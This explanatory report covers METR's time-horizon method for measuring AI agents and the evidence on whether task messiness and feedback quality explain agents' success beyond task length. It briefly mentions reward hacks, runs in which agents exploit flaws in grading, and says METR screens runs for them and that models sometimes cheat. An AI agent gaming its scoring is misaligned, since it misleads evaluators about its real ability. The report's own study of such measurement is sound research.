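# Task messiness and feedback quality as predictors of AI agent success

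## How do researchers measure an agent's success and the feedback it gets?

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps with tools, such as a command line, together with the software that runs it. The longer a task takes a skilled person, the less often an agent completes it, and task length predicts much of the difference in agents' success between tasks. But an agent can still always complete one task that takes a programmer two hours and always fail another that takes just as long. Researchers have mainly tried to explain this remaining difference by the messiness of the task and the quality of feedback. Messiness is a loose term for features of real work such as unclear goals, mistakes that nobody can undo and surroundings that change while the agent works. Feedback quality is how easily and how soon a person or a program can tell whether the work is any good.

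The answer affects which kinds of work people can hand to agents. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, includes both experiments with clear numerical results and conceptual arguments that no test can settle. If agents fail mainly at messy or hard-to-check work, their record on tidy programming tasks overstates how much of this research they could do. Much of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do.

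### Runs, task suites and human baselines

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Evaluators give the agent written instructions and a prepared computing environment. The model issues a command, reads the output and chooses its next command, repeating this until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and manages this loop.

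METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* presents its measurements and describes how staff make them. Staff first choose and adjust a scaffold on a small development set of tasks. They do six independent runs on every task in a separate test set, about 1,000 runs in all, and then look for reward hacks, which are runs in which the agent earned its score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide which to rescore.

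The collection of tasks is a task suite. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's method, combined three suites into one set of 170 tasks:

- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) has 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds. In one of them the agent picks out the shell script from a list of four file names.
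- HCAST contributes 97 software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. In a 56-minute example, the agent writes a Python script that converts data from one format to another, and has to work out the conversion rules from example files.
- RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each. One asks for a faster kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip.

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer.

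The times in that list come from human baselines. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from professionals in software, machine learning and security with about five years of experience on average. They had no baseline for 21 HCAST tasks, so they relied on researchers' estimates.

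The people timed were skilled in their fields but new to the particular task, which made them much slower. When METR timed people on proposed changes to its own code, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict but were lower than the maintainers' times would suggest. A "two-hour task" in this literature therefore means one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours, though someone who already knows the project might need twenty minutes.

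### The time-horizon formula

METR first turns every run into a success or a failure. Many tasks have only those two outcomes to begin with. Where the grading program returns a continuous score, the researchers set a threshold that represents human performance. For RE-Bench the threshold is the average score that experts reached in runs of seven to nine hours. Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve for each agent:

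p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

- p is the predicted probability that the agent completes the task.
- t is the task's length, the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon, which the researchers estimate from the runs.
- β, also an estimate from the runs, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

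When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person, not by how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. The logistic function equals 0.8 at x = ln 4 ≈ 1.386, and the logs of the two horizons differ by ln(60/12) = ln 5 ≈ 1.609. Dividing 1.386 by 1.609 gives β ≈ 0.86 in natural logs.

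If this agent attempts a four-hour task, the difference of the logs is ln(60/240) ≈ −1.386. Multiplying by 0.86 gives about −1.19, and σ(−1.19) ≈ 0.23, so the curve predicts success on about 23% of attempts at a task four times the agent's horizon. By symmetry, it predicts about 77% on a 15-minute task, so the agent should still fail nearly one time in four on a task much shorter than its horizon.

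An 80% horizon is less of an independent measurement than it looks, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. One of the paper's main authors points out in a later note for METR that an agent can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon by getting better at tasks near its 20% horizon, which flattens the curve.

### What length leaves over

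Task length explains much of the variation in average success across the original suite. Kwa and colleagues regressed success rates, averaged over all models, on the log of human time and got an R² of about 0.8. But a single agent's success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest. A predicted success rate of 50% at that length therefore mostly reflects a mixture of tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't.

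The excess success rate for a task is the agent's observed success rate minus the rate that the curve predicts from the task's length. If the agent in the worked example completes a four-hour task in three runs out of six, its excess is 50 − 23 = +27 percentage points. If it completes a one-hour task in one run out of six, its excess is 17 − 50 = −33 points. Researchers studying messiness then test whether the excess is lower on tasks with more untidy features. METR listed 16 such features.

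The excess success rate is the actual rate minus the predicted rate, so it includes any error in the prediction. Suppose the four-hour figure was a researcher's guess and a skilled person would really need two hours. The predicted rate would then be about 36%, and roughly half of the agent's 27-point advantage would vanish without any change in its behaviour. The assumed shape of the curve can also cause errors. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the log of human time. The line was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, meaning that half-hour tasks were hardly harder for the models than two-minute ones. Outside that range it was close to straight. METR's formula assumes a steady slope throughout, so part of the excess on short tasks may come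 from the formula rather than the tasks.

### Where feedback enters

People who say a task "has good feedback" can mean any of three things. In-run feedback is what an agent can learn about the quality of its work before submitting it, such as a test result, an error message or a running score. Final grading determines whether evaluators count the finished work as a success, and it comes too late to help the agent in that run. Training reward comes before the agent sees the task. Developers use it to improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well.

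The data-conversion task from HCAST shows that how success is measured and what feedback the agent gets can vary independently. The agent has example files, so it can run its script on them and check the output. If the task described the rules in prose instead of providing example files, a grading program could still compare the script's output with hidden answers, but the agent would have no way to check its work before submitting. If the agent kept its files but a colleague graded the script on whether the team could maintain it, the agent would have exact feedback on the output but none on readability, and the submission could fail for being hard to read.

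| Version of the task | During the run | Final grading | In training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example files, hidden answers | Good | Cheap and exact | Easy to produce a reward |
| Prose rules only, hidden answers | Almost none | Cheap and exact | Easy to produce a reward |
| Example files, colleague judges the script | Good on output, none on readability | Slow and costly | Hard to produce a reward for readability |

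The last column describes only what a developer could do. Outsiders usually don't know whether a particular model has practised on tasks like this one.

*RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, is designed to give strong feedback during a run. Every participant, human or AI, gets a working first solution, a machine with one to six high-end graphics processors and a way to score their own progress. An agent can therefore try a change, check the score, and keep or drop the change. Early agents benefited from this. They submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the human experts, and although most of those solutions improved nothing, two models each found a kernel that beat those of all nine experts who tried that task. Wijk and colleagues note that real research engineering has less clear objectives and longer feedback loops.

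There were early hints that agents do worse without such signals. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 63 failed runs, 31 by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. o1 adapted to its mistakes much better, but the researchers noticed that agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback loops or where they had to search for relevant information. This is an impression from transcripts of models that are now old, so it would need to be tested with a proper comparison.

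Such a comparison is difficult because the three kinds of feedback tend to occur together. A programmer who writes tests for a task makes it gradable, and the agent can often run those tests, or write similar ones, as it works. The task can also become training material. The METR author argues that anything a program can grade can serve as an environment for reinforcement learning, so a gradable benchmark must be more realistic than AI companies' own training tasks to avoid overestimating real-world performance. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, also credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics, and describes it as harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When an agent does well on a task with tests, the tests may have guided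 it during the run, or it may have practised on thousands of similar tasks beforehand, and its success rate alone can't distinguish these explanations.

### Automatic and holistic scoring

In automatic scoring, which METR also calls algorithmic scoring, a program grades the agent's work, for example by running the submitted code on hidden inputs or measuring its speed. In holistic scoring, a person judges whether the whole result is usable, including qualities that no test covers, such as clear documentation or a good fit with the surrounding code.

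Automatic scoring makes a thousand runs practical and applies one standard to all of them. But it misses whatever its author didn't think to encode, and agents can game it, which is why METR searches for reward hacks. Holistic scoring catches more, but it takes up experts' time, and experts can disagree. Newsroom America describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs holistically. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when holistic scoring by people replaces automatic scoring.

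### Current time horizons

The latest update logged on METR's web page, dated 8 May 2026, added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite, because it has too few tasks that the best models fail. A horizon is the task length at which an agent's success rate drops to half, so researchers can't locate it for an agent that completes nearly every task.

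The confidence intervals had been widening before the warning appeared. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies the values from METR's data file, lists Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the suite has few of the longest tasks and that their human completion times are more often guesses. By June the suite's ceiling was clear. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release, it could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities.

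*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, reports new measurements with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The main result, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, is that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task the best models complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In Kwa and colleagues' data for 2019 to early 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

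"About a work week" is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The published intervals mainly reflect which tasks are in the suite, but other choices also change the numbers. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The human times matter more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation, so the pace of improvement is much better established than the horizon of any one model.

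These figures all describe a narrow range of work. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite consists almost entirely of software, machine-learning and security tasks that a program can score, and METR designs them to be self-contained, with precise instructions and clear criteria for success. When METR applied the same method to other kinds of work, it found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. The narrow range also limits what researchers can learn from the suite about messiness and feedback. Even its messiest tasks are less messy than an ordinary job, and because every task is scored automatically, researchers cannot use the suite alone to compare these tasks with work that only a person can judge.

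## What did METR find when it scored tasks for messiness?

Kwa and colleagues found that each extra messy feature in a task was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower, relative to what the task's length predicted. The figure comes from a single regression on HCAST tasks, with models released by early 2025. METR still cites the result on its web page as one reason an eight-hour time horizon wouldn't mean AI can automate people's jobs.

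The researchers had some reason to expect that properties other than length mattered. Across tasks, the average correlation between two models' excess success rates was 0.38. For raw success rates it was 0.71, partly because every model does better on short tasks. If excess success came only from luck or the quirks of each model, the correlation would be close to zero. But some of the 0.38 could come from errors in the human times, because a wrong time shifts the prediction for every model in the same direction.

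### What the transcripts suggested

The researchers first noticed the effects of messiness while reading transcripts of agents' runs. They picked five sets of task families on which newer models had clearly improved, including training machine-learning models and reverse engineering compiled programs. Contractors then read every run by every model on those tasks, mainly to find out what had improved, but they also noted what still went wrong.

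All the models often had trouble telling whether their answers were right when they had no unit tests, answer-checking script or other easy way to check. Agents also tended to start work before looking for useful information. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file that documented the programming interface the agent had to use. Agents typically guessed how the interface worked and opened the file only after an error message. In a security exercise, agents had to open a file with an unknown text encoding, and even the best models tried one encoding after another. The researchers never saw an agent run the standard command that would have identified the encoding.

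Two of the hardest tasks for their length were "blackbox" and "symbolic regression". In both, the agent has to work out a hidden function while testing as few inputs as possible, whereas in ordinary debugging it could just run the program again. Suppose a function returns 4 when the input is 2. It might double the input, square it or add two. Testing 3 would identify the function, because the three candidates give 6, 9 and 5. Testing 0 would rule out adding two but not distinguish doubling from squaring, so the agent would need another test.

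Kwa and colleagues also sorted the 63 failed runs from GPT-4 and o1 into types. "Premature task abandonment" accounted for 16 of o1's 32 failures and 8 of GPT-4's 31. In these runs the agent gave up with a nonsensical answer or submitted a solution without checking it. Because the category combines the two, it can't be used to count how many failures came from poor feedback. The researchers add that o1's failures happened on harder tasks, which may explain its larger share.

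Transcripts like these can suggest why agents fail, but they can't show how much any one property matters. The hidden-function tasks involve scarce feedback, an unfamiliar system and difficult reasoning, any of which could have caused the failures. The researchers therefore rated all the longer tasks against a fixed list of properties.

### The 16 factors

The researchers listed 16 properties, which they call messiness factors. They chose ones they expected to make real-world tasks harder than METR's and to affect how well agents perform. The first six in this table concern feedback or success criteria.

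| Group | Factor | A task has it if... |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and success criteria | No provided verification | the agent gets no ready-made way to check its answer or score during the run, and checking takes real work |
| Feedback and success criteria | Limited resource, such as checks | success depends on careful use of something the agent can't easily replenish, such as a fixed number of queries to a checker |
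| Feedback and success criteria | Difficult counterfactuals | the agent can't easily tell whether its own actions or something else caused an effect |
| Feedback and success criteria | Not purely automatic scoring | a program doesn't do all the grading, or doesn't check one of the rules in the instructions |
| Feedback and success criteria | Non-explicit scoring | the instructions leave out part of how the scoring works, and this makes the best course of action uncertain |
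| Feedback and success criteria | Implicit generalizability | a result could meet every stated condition and still be useless for its evident purpose, and the grading covers this |
| Mistakes | Not easily resettable | the agent can't easily get back to the starting state |
| Mistakes | Irreversible mistakes | a person with weak skills for the field would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their possible score in the first half of the work |
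| Surroundings | Dynamic environment | the surroundings change in important ways even if the agent does nothing |
| Surroundings | Exploited weaknesses | an opponent or a program takes advantage of the agent's poor choices |
| Surroundings | Real-time coordination | the agent has to coordinate with others or manage several live processes at once |
| Origin and novelty | Real-life source | it comes from real work or represents a complete real task, and nobody has cut it down to something easier |
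| Origin and novelty | Information seeking | the agent has to find out things it couldn't be expected to know beforehand |
| Origin and novelty | Novel situation | an unusual constraint or property makes it much harder or less routine |
| Changes to the agent | Self-modification | the agent has to change part of itself or its tools, build a new tool, or create data for doing so |
| Changes to the agent | Self-improvement | the agent has to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |

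Three of the factors, no provided verification, limited checks and difficult counterfactuals, concern feedback during a run. The paper's example of difficult counterfactuals is an agent trying to speed up a distributed computing system that sometimes slows down or fails for reasons the instructions don't mention. If the system fails just after the agent makes a change, the agent has to work out whether the change caused the failure. The limited-resource factor is broader, since it covers any one-time supply that matters more than the usual limits on time and tokens.

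The other three feedback factors concern final grading. Implicit generalizability applies, for example, when a task asks for a small, accurate language model. An agent could meet the stated accuracy requirement with a model that takes a minute to produce each token, but nobody could use it. Scoring is non-explicit if, for example, the grade combines two qualities with unknown weights, so the agent can't judge how much of one to trade for the other. A question about the number of days in March 2022 doesn't count, even without scoring instructions, because the agent would do the same thing either way.

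The list has no factor for whether developers have trained models on similar work, so readers can't tell from the count whether models struggle because of the features or because they have had little practice at messy tasks.

### How the labels became a score

Two METR contractors and one researcher labelled each HCAST and RE-Bench task as having or lacking each property, leaving out the single-step SWAA tasks. Some of the labels required considerable judgement. To label irreversible mistakes, for example, they had to estimate how likely someone at the 20th percentile of people with a background in the field was to make a mistake. The appendix defining the factors gives no figure for how often the labellers agreed. Random disagreement would usually make the measured relationship weaker than the real one.

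A task's messiness score is the number of properties it has out of 16. Each property adds one point, so the possibility of permanently ruining the task counts as much as an unusual constraint. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score 9 to 15, higher than any task in the data.

The scores are low because of how METR builds its tasks. Kwa and colleagues list five general differences between the suite and real work, and all five correspond to messiness factors:

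- A program scores every task. A task can still earn the point for scoring that isn't purely automatic if the program fails to check a rule.
- No task involves other autonomous agents, although in five of them the agent writes code that has to withstand an adversary.
- Few HCAST tasks make efficient use of a limited resource important.
- Very few tasks punish a single mistake, partly because such tasks would make it more expensive to collect human baselines.
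- The surroundings usually stay the same unless the agent changes them.

Almost none of METR's tasks involved irreversible mistakes or changing surroundings, two standard examples of messiness, so we can't learn much about their effects from its regression. The result depends mostly on other factors.

### The regression

Kwa and colleagues compared messiness with excess success across the HCAST tasks. They fitted a straight line:

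excess success = a + b · m

Here m is the task's messiness score, a is the excess the line predicts for a task with no messy features, and b is the change in excess for each additional feature. They found b = −0.081, so each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower. They describe the line as an approximation meant to give a rough idea of the effect's size.

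The slope b measures only how much more messiness hurts agents than people. If a property makes a task slower for people, the human baseline gets longer and the curve already predicts fewer successes for the agent. A property can also slow people down without hurting an agent, as happened in one small test where METR scrambled file names.

The regression's R² was 0.251, so messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variance in excess success between HCAST tasks. This doesn't mean it explained a quarter of agents' failures, because excess success is the difference between actual success and the success predicted from task length. In the original suite, length accounted for about 80% of the variance in tasks' average success, and a quarter of the remaining 20% is 5% of the total. This estimate is rough because the 80% includes the SWAA tasks, which people finish in seconds and recent models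 almost always pass. Among HCAST tasks alone, length probably explains less of the variance and messiness more.

The slope is unlikely to be due to chance alone. In an ordinary unweighted regression on 97 independent tasks, these values of b and R² would imply a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 11 percentage points per messy feature. HCAST tasks aren't fully independent, since they come from 46 families of similar tasks. With only 46 independent observations, the interval would be about 4 to 12 points, still well away from zero.

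But there are too few tasks to estimate 16 separate effects reliably. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the paper's main authors, says the team did the minimum work needed for a sufficiently robust main result, because making tasks and timing people were both very expensive. As a result, the data are insufficient for some secondary and subset analyses. Kwa and colleagues report the slope only for the total score, so their result can't show whether the six feedback factors matter more than the other ten, or whether poor in-run feedback does more harm than unclear grading.

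### Two tasks of equal length

If an agent has a 50% time horizon of one hour, the curve predicts that it will succeed on half of its attempts at any task that takes a skilled person an hour.

In task A, the agent writes a function to match a table of example inputs and outputs. The task has two messy features. Task B, which resembles "blackbox", has the same two and three more: the agent has to probe an unfamiliar system (information seeking), it has only 20 probes (limited resource), and it has no ready-made way to check its answer (no provided verification). The messiness scores are 2 and 5, so the line predicts a gap of 3 × 8.1 = 24.3 percentage points.

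We can turn the gap into two success rates if we assume that a task of average messiness, 3.2, has an excess of zero. Task A is 1.2 points tidier than average, which adds 1.2 × 8.1 ≈ 10 percentage points, so the agent should succeed about 60% of the time. Task B is 1.8 points messier than average, which subtracts about 15 percentage points, so the agent should succeed about 35% of the time.

This example defines excess success as the observed rate minus the predicted rate, as does the caption of the paper's plot of messiness against excess success. But in an appendix on how strongly models' results correlate, Kwa and colleagues divide that difference by the predicted rate. If b referred to this ratio, three points of messiness would lower success by 24.3% of the predicted 50%, or about 12 percentage points. The agent would succeed about 55% of the time on task A and 43% on task B. The paper's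 statement that each point reduces mean success rates "by roughly 8.1%" fits either definition, but the caption is probably the better guide because it describes the relevant plot.

The line works badly for tasks far from the agent's horizon. For a four-hour task, the curve from the earlier example predicts a success rate of 23%. Subtracting 24 points for three extra messy features would give an impossible success rate of −1%.

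Errors in the human times can produce gaps as large as the one in the example. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. If a supposed one-hour task really takes three hours, the example agent's predicted success rate should be about 28% instead of 50%.

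Random timing errors mostly cancel out over many tasks, but errors related to messiness don't. METR times only successful attempts, so if many people fail at a messy task, the recorded time may come from those who found it unusually easy. That would make the task look too short and the agents' results too poor. The opposite error is also possible, because the longest recorded times in noisy data tend to be overestimates, and longer tasks in the suite tend to be messier. That would make agents look too good on some of the messiest tasks. The published figures don't show which error is larger.

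### Longer tasks and the choice of factors

Kwa and colleagues found that messier tasks tend to be longer, and that very few short tasks have high messiness scores. A simple comparison between messy and tidy tasks would therefore also compare long tasks with short ones. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's headline result should have been the messier half of the tasks, on which no model exceeded 30%, but some of that poor performance comes from the length of the tasks.

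Excess success removes the effect of task length only if the curve predicts well at every length. METR later found that its logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on the easiest tasks. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, which makes the fitted curve too shallow. It then predicts too many successes on tasks far longer than the agent's horizon, so those tasks would have negative excess success even if they weren't messy at all. Those tasks also tend to be the messy ones, so error in the curve may account for some of the 8.1 points.

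How the factors were chosen could also exaggerate the effect. Kwa and colleagues write that the factors are "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models". They chose properties they thought were relevant to models' performance and expected each one to make tasks harder, partly because they had watched agents struggle on the same suite. Suppose a researcher sees agents fail at "blackbox", adds scarce probes to the list and then gives "blackbox" a point for having them. That task will contribute to a negative slope, but it can't be independent evidence that scarce probes cause failure. A list made before anyone had seen the agents' results would be a fairer test.

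The researchers also warned that messiness corrections to predictions might be less accurate for much older or much newer models. Symbolic regression has since become an example. METR reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 failed every run of one version of the task, while its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded in 83% of runs. The task's messiness score hadn't changed. This version is public, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the suite's public tasks.

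Newer models also do well on a separate set of hidden-function problems. In *BBQ-Bench*, by Wu, Zhang and Zhang, models had to identify functions by querying inputs of their choice. Recent models beat the people who tried the same problems, and Gemini 3 Pro scored highest. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a 2026 reanalysis of METR's tasks with more recent models, used a different list of factors, rated by GPT-5.4, and found mostly null results. The original slope of 8.1 points is therefore a poor basis for adjusting predictions about current agents, even on the kinds of tasks that METR measured.

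## Is messiness itself what makes agents fail?

The evidence doesn't show that messiness itself makes agents fail. METR's regression compares different tasks, and a messy task usually differs from a tidy one in other ways, such as its subject and how much similar work the model was trained on. To isolate the effect of messiness, researchers would have to make a single task messier, change nothing else, and run agents and time people on both versions. In METR's one attempt at this, the agent did better on the messier version.

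### The scrambled-files test

Kwa and colleagues started from an HCAST task in which the agent looks up a fact in nested folders of research documents. The question in the prompt was how many tasks the best-performing agent completed "according to the AR report". For the messier version, they replaced the folder names with random numbers and gave the files meaningless names such as "final" and "my_file". They also removed the mention of the AR report from the prompt and told the agent only that the answer was somewhere in the folder.

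| Version | Success rate of o1 | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% | 24 minutes |
| Scrambled | 50% | 53 minutes |

People took more than twice as long, as one would expect, but o1 improved because the original prompt had been misleading it. That prompt called the document the "AR report", but its name was "ARA report". Often o1 searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing and guessed. Without that phrase, it searched more broadly and found the document more often.

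The researchers changed the file names and the prompt at the same time, so we can't tell from the result what either change did alone. Scrambled names may well have hurt o1 while the new prompt helped it more. Separating the two effects would require two more versions of the task, one with scrambled files and the old prompt, and one with the original files and the new prompt. The human times have the same problem, because people also lost the hint about which report to look for.

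The 16-point improvement might even be due to chance. The researchers made about a hundred runs across the two versions. If the runs were split evenly, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about −3 to +35 points.

The test is still useful because it shows that excess success can change for reasons that have little to do with the agent. With o1's time horizon of 39 minutes and the slope from the earlier worked example (0.86), the curve predicts a success rate of 60% on a 24-minute task and 43% on a 53-minute task. o1's excess success rose from −26 points on the original to +7 on the scrambled version. About half of that 33-point rise came from people taking longer on the scrambled version, which lowered the predicted success rate by 17 points.

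### Leaving information out of the instructions

Researchers have since found a cleaner way to vary one kind of messiness, unclear instructions. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents have to fix 500 real issues (mostly bug reports) from open-source Python projects. As *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes, GPT-5 first labelled the kinds of information in each issue, then rewrote the issue three times, leaving out a random selection of those kinds. The researchers checked 50 of the 1,500 rewrites by hand.

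This design has two advantages over the scrambled-files test. The bug stays the same, so a drop in success should come from the missing information. And because the omissions are random, the researchers can't favour whatever they expect to make agents fail, as METR may have done when it chose its messiness factors. But missing information slows people down too. To learn whether it hurts agents more, someone would also have to time programmers on the rewritten issues.

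When instructions are unclear, the grading may also be at fault. SWE-bench uses tests from the change that originally fixed the issue, and those tests can require details that the issue never mentions, so an agent could fix the bug and still fail because it chose a different name. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of 300 tasks from a smaller version of the benchmark, in which 10% of the descriptions lacked necessary information, such as a required name or the exact wording of a message.

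In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal, 2026), judges flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks as having tests that demand unstated details. The 30 best submissions to the benchmark solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. This 57-point gap overstates the penalty for unclear instructions, because 61% of the 2,186 failed patches on flagged tasks passed when Aggarwal relaxed the tests. Counting those patches as successes would add about 44 solved tasks per submission, out of roughly 115 flagged ones, which would raise the 31% to about 70% and shrink the gap to 18 points.

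Some of the patches that pass only the looser tests may be wrong, since those tests also catch fewer real mistakes, but most of the apparent penalty seems to come from tests that reject acceptable work. METR's tasks are probably less prone to this, because Kwa and colleagues confirmed that at least one person could complete each task from the instructions. But one of METR's 16 factors is incomplete information about scoring, and part of its effect could also come from scoring that rejects acceptable work.

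SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, fills in missing details by adding explicit requirements to its issues. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that this reduces ambiguity but also changes the task. Working out what a user wants is part of a programmer's job, and an agent given a list of requirements no longer has to do it.

### Testing the factors separately

METR's regression used only the total messiness score. The 2026 reanalysis of METR's tasks tried to find out which individual factors matter. Its author put GPT-5.4 inside the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task, with the same tools an agent would have, and had it rate the task on about 25 factors, nearly all of them yes-or-no. They included:

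| Factor | A task has it if... |
|---|---|
| Cheap exact scoring | the agent can check its exact score cheaply and as often as it likes |
| Diagnostic feedback | the agent learns more during the run than a bare score, for example from error messages |
| Cheap reset | the agent can't get into a state that is hard to recover from |
| Close to training distribution | it resembles tasks on which developers have probably trained models |
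| Only known approaches | the agent can solve it by combining approaches it already knows, including roughly how to implement them |
| ESNI (Ryan Greenblatt's label) | it is a software task, the agent can cheaply check a good proxy for its score, and it needs no new ideas |

The author compared these ratings with each task's residual, which is the success rate that a model's time-horizon curve predicts minus the rate the model achieved. This is excess success with the sign reversed, so a positive residual means that the task is harder for the model than its length suggests. The author averaged the residuals of two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex). For example, if the curves predicted success rates of 80%, 85%, 70% and 75% on a task, and the models achieved 60%, 70%, 40% and 50%, the residuals would be 20, 15, 30 and 25 points, with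 an average of 22.5. Averaging reduces the influence of luck and of any one model's quirks, but it doesn't remove errors in the human times.

The analysis found almost no clear effects. Before running it in full, the author had named three factors as the most promising, one of them a version of ESNI without the software condition. Their effects were small and uncertain, and one was in the opposite direction to the one expected. In a wider set of factors, the only one with a significant effect in the expected direction was "only known approaches", and it was barely significant on one of three measures.

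The author had to correct for the number of factors tested. Testing 20 factors that have no effect, and accepting any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, would yield one false discovery on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 20 factors the threshold for each is 0.25%. This is stricter than necessary when factors overlap, as many of these do, since some are combinations of others. But few factors were significant even without the correction, and some of those had the opposite effect from the one expected.

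The reanalysis could easily have missed an effect as large as the one METR estimated, which was eight points for each messy feature. Assuming 160 tasks and a residual standard deviation of 30 points, a factor present in half the tasks has to show a difference of about 13 points to pass the corrected threshold. If only 16 tasks lack the factor, the difference has to be about 22 points. METR had a better chance of detecting an effect because it pooled all its factors into one score. The null result is therefore compatible with METR's finding and isn't good evidence that feedback doesn't matter.

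The author suggests several other reasons for the lack of signal. GPT-5.4's ratings looked reasonable in spot checks, but the checks were few and some factor definitions were vague. Yes-or-no ratings also don't capture differences of degree. If a model cheats, the run scores zero, even if the model could have solved the task honestly. Some tasks rely on websites that may have changed since METR timed people on the tasks. The author still thinks that agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, but is now less confident that simple, measurable properties can describe the difference.

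*Agent psychometrics* (2026) reports that information from a task's tests, its reference solution and the state of the code base helps to predict which agents will solve it. But the method turns this information into long lists of numbers that don't correspond to properties anyone could name and then change in an experiment. Agents also don't have the reference solution when they attempt the task. So even accurate predictions from this method don't show what made a task hard.

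### Restriction of range

The first limitation listed in the reanalysis is the narrowness of METR's suite. A property that hardly varies within a sample can't show much of an effect there, a problem statisticians call restriction of range.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks where it can check its work and 30% of equally long tasks where it can't. The true effect of being able to check is then 50 percentage points. Three researchers each try to measure this effect with 100 tasks, but the second and third mislabel some of them.

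| Tasks in the sample | Wrong labels | Success on tasks labelled checkable | Success on tasks labelled uncheckable | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 checkable, 50 uncheckable | 0 | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| 95 checkable, 5 uncheckable | 7 | 79% | 60% | 19 points |
| 100 checkable | 10 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

The second researcher labels ten tasks uncheckable, but only four of them are. The group's average success rate is therefore (4 × 30 + 6 × 80)/10 = 60%, which hides most of the effect, and with only ten tasks, chance could easily hide the rest. The third researcher finds no effect because all the tasks labelled uncheckable are in fact checkable. Perfect labels wouldn't help, since there would be no tasks in the uncheckable group to compare.

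METR's suite is like the third sample in its final grading, because a program scores every task. It is closer to the second in the feedback agents can get during a run. Agents can run tests or score themselves on many tasks, but on a few, such as "blackbox", checking takes a lot of resources. Studies of METR's suite might therefore detect a large effect of in-run feedback, but they provide no evidence about work that only a person can grade.

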